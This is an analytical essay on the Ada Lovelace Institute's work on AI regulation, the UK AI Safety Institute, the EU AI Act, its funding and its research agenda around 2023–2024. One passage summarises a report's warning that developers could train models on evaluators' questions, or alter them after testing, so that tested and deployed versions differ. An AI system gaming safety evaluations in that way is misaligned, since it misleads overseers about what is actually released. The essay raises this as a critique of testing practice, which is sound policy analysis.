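On jobs and benefits, the Institute has a much stronger argument than the UK Government. In the Government's own hypothetical example, an accountancy firm's recruitment software rejects a Ms Smith for a job that clearly suits her. A foreign company had trained the underlying model on biased employment data. Equality law makes it difficult to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable, even though the firm may be the least able to fix the model. Ministers could already describe this problem clearly in 2024, so it is hard to see what more they needed to understand before acting on it. Waiting made more sense for the most capable models, because even their developers did not always know what the models could do before testing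 them.

The argument about money is less exact. In October Birtwistle spoke of tens of millions of pounds a year for each regulator, while in February he compared the £10 million with the hundreds of millions that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. Both figures suggest that £10 million was small, but neither is an estimate of what regulating AI would cost.

The Government's response reproduced the Institute's diagram of the foundation model supply chain to show which companies future rules would cover, but the Government did not adopt the Institute's timetable.

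### Testing without powers

The AI Safety Institute was the UK Government's main way of learning about advanced models. The Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff doubted that the AI Safety Institute's approach was working, having spoken to dozens of specialists in evaluating AI and in the safety of products such as medicines.

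The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits to Davies, Andrew Strait and Birtwistle, raises doubts about safety tests of AI models. It argues that developers could train a model on the questions evaluators would ask, and that a small later change could undo a model's safeguards, so the version the public used might differ from the one that passed the tests. It also argues that regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know what it is for, but a model has no fixed use, so a test of GPT-4 gives little idea of whether an app built on it is safe for its users.

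Davies, Strait and Birtwistle saw limited access to models as another weakness. Citing press reports, they wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the AI Safety Institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. When the safety institute did get access, it could usually question the model but not see the training data. They wanted Parliament to let the safety institute and other regulators demand access and block unsafe releases. They also wanted the safety institute to work with sector regulators on tests of AI products in particular settings.

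The Government had never promised certificates of safety, and had stated in its February response that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Government disagreed over whether anyone should have the job of declaring systems safe. The comparison with medicines supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about powers, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model with no defined use. A regulator would need some other standard for deciding that such a model is too dangerous to release, and *Safety first?* does not provide one. Its plan for testing particular products is easier to put into practice.

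### Birtwistle's part and Bennett's

Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, contributed to the July report, co-wrote the September article and *Safety first?*, gave the evidence to the Lords and made the February statement. Bennett is not named on any of them, so Birtwistle was the Institute's named representative on British AI regulation for most of her term.

Bennett may still have been involved. An organisation usually sends its specialist to a parliamentary committee, and the director's job was to see that the research agenda got done. Her own speeches closely fit the policy work. She asked for better-equipped regulators after the July report, and in May she used the Post Office scandal as a warning, as Birtwistle had in February. This suggests a shared position, which she may have helped to shape or may have learned from her colleagues. Either way, it would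 be wrong to credit her with the 18 recommendations or to treat Birtwistle's phrases as hers.

### The EU AI Act

The Institute had also been trying to influence the EU's AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for those it classifies as high-risk. The Act was important to a British institute too because it applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market. Nuffield says the Act included over half of the Institute's recommendations.

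Much of this work came before Bennett became interim director. In April 2022, EU Reporter's *‘Globally significant’ AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* summarised the Institute's proposals for rights to complain and to take collective action, a voice for civil society in setting standards, and a wider view of risk that included harm to the environment. Computer Weekly reported that the Institute also wanted the Act to call organisations that use AI "deployers" instead of "users", to distinguish them from the people they use it on.

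Several of these ideas are in the final Act, which refers to deployers, lets people complain to the authorities that supervise the market, and allows consumer bodies to bring collective actions. These matches make Nuffield's claim plausible but do not prove it. The Institute's 2022 paper contained 18 recommendations, so "over half" would mean at least ten, and the total depends on how one counts partial successes. Others in Brussels were pressing for similar changes, so the matches do not prove the Institute's influence either.

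Under Bennett, the Institute continued this work as the negotiators settled the text. *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* backed the European Parliament's proposal for permanent groups of developers and other interested parties to advise on foundation models. The final Act allows its advisory forum to create standing subgroups. The Institute's support was useful, but it is a poor basis for claiming credit because the idea was Parliament's. The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, so the success came during Bennett's term, though many of the proposals dated from Kind's.

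### The demands in late 2026

Britain still has no dedicated AI law. In *AI regulation in the UK*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood thought that limited legislation on advanced models might arrive in the latter part of 2026. But in December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

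The data bill that the Institute opposed lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later revised Article 22 and gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports on a later Institute study, which found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants.

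The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has grown into a substantial research body. It says it tests leading models before and after launch, shares its testing software and funds outside research. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, based on how real users ask the question in five languages. That is a little closer to the testing in realistic conditions that *Safety first?* recommended. But AISI still has no statutory power to stop a release, and its early access to models depends on its relations with the companies.

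The European Commission has such powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

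## Whether the research agenda held steady

Besides its work on regulation, the Institute ran surveys, public panels and long studies of health care and local government, and many of these projects lasted longer than Bennett's 13 months in charge. The fullest account of them is in three annual reports by the Institute's main funder, the Nuffield Foundation. *Annual report and financial statements 2022* covers Kind's last full year and sets out plans for 2023. The 2023 report covers Kind's last four months and Bennett's first eight, and *Annual report and financial statements 2024* covers the end of Bennett's term and the start of Marcus's.

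Nuffield created and funds the Institute, so it has reason to describe the Institute's work generously. Its 2023 and 2024 reports both credit the Institute with the same success, getting over half of its recommendations into the EU AI Act. The 2024 report also expands "GPAI", which means general-purpose AI in the Act, as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, so its writers were not always close to the research. The reports are more reliable about money, because auditors check the accounts.

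### Money and staff

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Kind | Kind | Kind, then Bennett | Bennett, then Marcus |
| Spending | £2.07m | £2.72m | £2.99m | £3.23m |
| Part of spending paid for by outside grants | £0.92m | £1.13m | £0.57m | £1.62m |
| Outside grants received | £1.42m | £0.72m | £0.33m | £1.86m |
| Average number of staff | 15.4 | 19.8 | 27.3 | 27.7 |

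The Institute's spending grew by 31% in 2022, before Bennett became Interim Director, then by 10% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Inflation accounted for most of the 2023 rise.

The average number of staff rose by 38% in 2023, but most of the hiring had happened under Kind, since the Institute already had 25 staff at the end of 2022. Staff numbers rose much faster than spending in 2023, perhaps because the Institute commissioned less outside work than in 2022, when it paid for papers by law professors and an independent legal review of biometrics. Nuffield's accounts combine salaries and commissioned research, so they don't show whether it did.

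The larger change was in the Institute's sources of funding. Outside grants covered 42% of its spending in 2022, 19% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Nuffield made up the difference in 2023 from money it had already set aside for the Institute, and that fund fell from £4.3 million to £2.8 million over the year. Outside donors usually pay for particular projects, so the Institute was probably freer to change subject under Bennett than under Kind or Marcus.

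The 2023 accounts are not a fair measure of Bennett's fundraising. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation*, a grant record from a large American charity, lists a 2023 award of $500,000 over two years for the Institute. That was about £400,000, more than all the outside grants Nuffield recorded for the Institute in 2023, so at least part of it must belong to other years' accounts. Grants also take months to negotiate, so some of the £1.86 million recorded in 2024 may well have come from applications the Institute made under Bennett, but the accounts do not break it down by donor or month.

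The MacArthur grant was for bringing people together, building evidence and shaping policy. Nuffield had described the Institute's work in almost the same words in 2022. MacArthur was paying for more of that work, particularly on policy in Europe and beyond.

### What Kind left in progress

In 2022 the Institute had five research programmes, covering biometrics, algorithms in public services, how regulation should develop, health data and pandemic technology, and practical ways to make AI developers ethical and accountable. The main reorganisation of these years also took place before Bennett arrived. At the end of 2022, the Institute reorganised its researchers into three groups, covering emerging technology and industry, law and policy, and public services and social justice.

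Several 2023 publications came from work that Kind had started. *Access denied?* concluded a three-year project with the Health Foundation on inequality in digital health services. The Institute trained six people with experience of poverty to interview others in their communities, and identified problems such as digital exclusion, poor data and a lack of public confidence in how the health service uses data. Nuffield's plans for 2023, which it wrote no earlier than April, still listed this report and a study of AI and genomics with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics as forthcoming, so both almost certainly came out under Bennett.

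The Institute also continued its work on biometrics, such as facial recognition. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office asked the Institute to reconvene its Citizens' Biometrics Council, a panel of members of the public that first met in 2020, to discuss the regulator's proposals. The regulator confirmed in August 2023 that it had used the panel's views in its guidance. Labour proposed several amendments on biometrics that the Institute had drafted for the data protection bill. The amendments failed, as the Institute had expected. In 2024 the Institute was still pressing the Home Secretary for a law on biometrics.

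Kind's last set of plans also promised new research on climate change, education and gender. The gender research appeared in 2024 as a study of how computer systems in English general practice record the gender of transgender and non-binary patients. The education research became a joint project with Nuffield, which had already planned a research post on education and AI in 2022. The project's first review, *A learning curve?*, appeared in early 2025, when Marcus was director. Nuffield mentioned climate technologies among the Institute's subjects in 2023 but named no publication about them. It also did not mention the planned synthesis of lessons from COVID-19 technologies, though an annual report need not list everything.

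Kind's plans also included research on councils that use predictive analytics, software that estimates, for example, which residents may need help. The Institute observed the early use of such a system by Barking and Dagenham council in London and published the results in 2024. It found that frontline workers needed to understand what the system was meant to produce and to trust its accuracy, and that the public had to see it as legitimate.

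Other work probably began under Bennett. In 2024, after a year of research, the Institute published two reports on how councils buy AI and called for a national taskforce to help councils. It also joined a committee, alongside techUK, advising the Trades Union Congress on a draft bill to regulate AI at work, which the TUC published in April 2024. This followed naturally from the Institute's July 2023 report on the gaps in British regulation.

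Research can take years to reach print, so the reports published during Bennett's term often reflected Kind's decisions, and some of Bennett's own decisions produced results only under Marcus. Because of this delay, the research agenda would look steady under almost any short directorship.

### The turn to foundation models

The clearest change of subject in 2023 was the growing work on foundation models. Neither Nuffield's account of the Institute in 2022 nor its plans for 2023 mention these models or ChatGPT. A year later, Nuffield described research on the models' risks and opportunities and on how public services could use them safely and fairly. The Institute also published an explainer, *What is a foundation model?*, which the Government cited in a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit. In *Reflections on the Nuffield Foundation’s 2023 highlights*, Gardam called the Institute "a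 powerful voice" on the impact and regulation of generative AI.

The Institute had begun to work on general-purpose AI under Kind, a human rights lawyer, before Bennett, a data scientist, took over. The Government's white paper of March 2023 had already cited an Institute blog post on the supply chain of general-purpose AI three times, although Nuffield's report on 2022 did not mention the Institute's work on the subject.

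Demand is a better explanation. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. The Government then published a white paper and held a summit, and the Institute wanted to respond to both. Nuffield gave this explanation too, writing that greater awareness of AI had "implications for the scope and direction of Ada's work". An institute for AI and society would probably have responded to ChatGPT in 2023 under any director.

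Bennett may have made the change faster or better informed, but there isn't enough evidence to separate her influence from that of outside events. Doing so would require comparing the institute with a similar one that faced the same events without changing its director, or comparing several interim directors at this one. The work continued under Marcus, but so did public interest in the technology, so its continuation doesn't show how much Bennett mattered either.

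The Institute had more choice about which questions to ask. It mostly applied its existing concerns to the new technology, asking who along the supply chain should be responsible for harm and whether public bodies could use the models fairly. It could have moved towards studying the loss of control that worried Bengio.

### One survey under three directors

Work on the Institute's survey with the Alan Turing Institute, which came up at Chatham House, took place under all three directors. Nuffield reported the survey as part of the Institute's work in 2022, when Kind was in charge, and two public research councils paid for it. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of about 4,000 people what they knew about 17 uses of AI, what experience they had of them and how they felt about them. The uses included facial recognition, assessing cancer risk and deciding who was eligible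 for welfare.

Asking about each use separately was sensible because a single question about "AI" would hide differences in a person's views. Someone may welcome software that spots cancer early and still object to software that stops their benefits.

The results came out in June 2023, the month after Bennett took over. The public's preference for laws and regulations supported the calls for new ones that the Institute was about to make. Bennett did not start the survey, but under her the Institute presented it to a parliamentary group on AI. In October it published a review of other studies, which found strong public support for protecting privacy and other basic rights and for regulating AI. According to the Nuffield Foundation, this strengthened the Institute's case before the Summit.

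The Institute commissioned a second round in 2024 and published it in March 2025, under Marcus. It covered technologies from autonomous weapons to tools that predict cancer, and was partly meant to track changes in attitudes and trust. The first round is a valuable baseline because the Institute planned it before generative AI became an everyday topic. Any change between the rounds could have many causes, including people's own experience of chatbots and two years of news about them.

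The repeat of the survey shows that interest in public opinion came from the Institute more than from any one director. The Institute had run a national survey on facial recognition as early as 2019. But the repeat is weak evidence of continuity, because a survey becomes more useful with each repetition, and even a director who wanted to change a great deal would have good reason to keep it.

### Marcus's plans

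The plans that Nuffield published at the end of Bennett's term were much vaguer than Kind's, which had listed particular studies and publications for the year ahead. The plans for 2024, in a report that Nuffield's trustees approved that May, discussed elections, the EU AI Act and the next international summits, but named hardly any projects. The strategy for "2025 and beyond" was to be refined with Marcus. One would expect this from an interim director with a few weeks left, and it is some of the best evidence that Bennett did not try to set a new long-term course.

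Marcus spent the second half of 2024 asking staff, the board and others where the Institute should focus. In the Nuffield Foundation's report on 2024, Gavin Kelly, the Foundation's new chief executive, promised a new strategy for the Institute in 2025. He said the strategy would put the interests of people and society at the heart of debates on AI, which is close to the mission the Institute had always had.

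The more detailed plans in the same report add some new subjects. The Institute intended to study AI assistants, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and who is liable when they cause harm. It also wanted to do more on public compute (computing power that serves public purposes) and industrial policy (how governments support an industry). Both are relevant to who controls AI as well as how regulators should treat it.

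The Institute also complained of a "vision gap", meaning that companies and governments were developing and using AI without democratic input or a clear idea of the society they wanted. Under Bennett it had mostly argued about rules, powers and the meaning of safety, while the new plans gave more weight to what AI should be for. Nuffield published the plans unsigned, so they are evidence of the Institute's direction in Marcus's first year but not necessarily of Marcus's own views.

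The Institute continued much of its other work, including on public services and public attitudes, and helped with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models after the AI Act passed. At the international meetings on AI safety in Seoul and San Francisco in 2024, it again asked for tests of AI in real settings and for legal powers to replace voluntary agreements. Even the new emphasis on power had a precedent in *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power*, one of the main reports of Kind's last full year.

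Under Marcus, the Institute also wanted to be an "honest broker", free from capture by private or public interests. This was harder in 2024 than in 2023, because outside grants now paid for half its spending. The partners Nuffield named that year were mostly charitable foundations, universities and research programmes, and none was a leading AI company. Even so, donors can influence which questions researchers have time to study, and Nuffield was revising its policy on outside funding.
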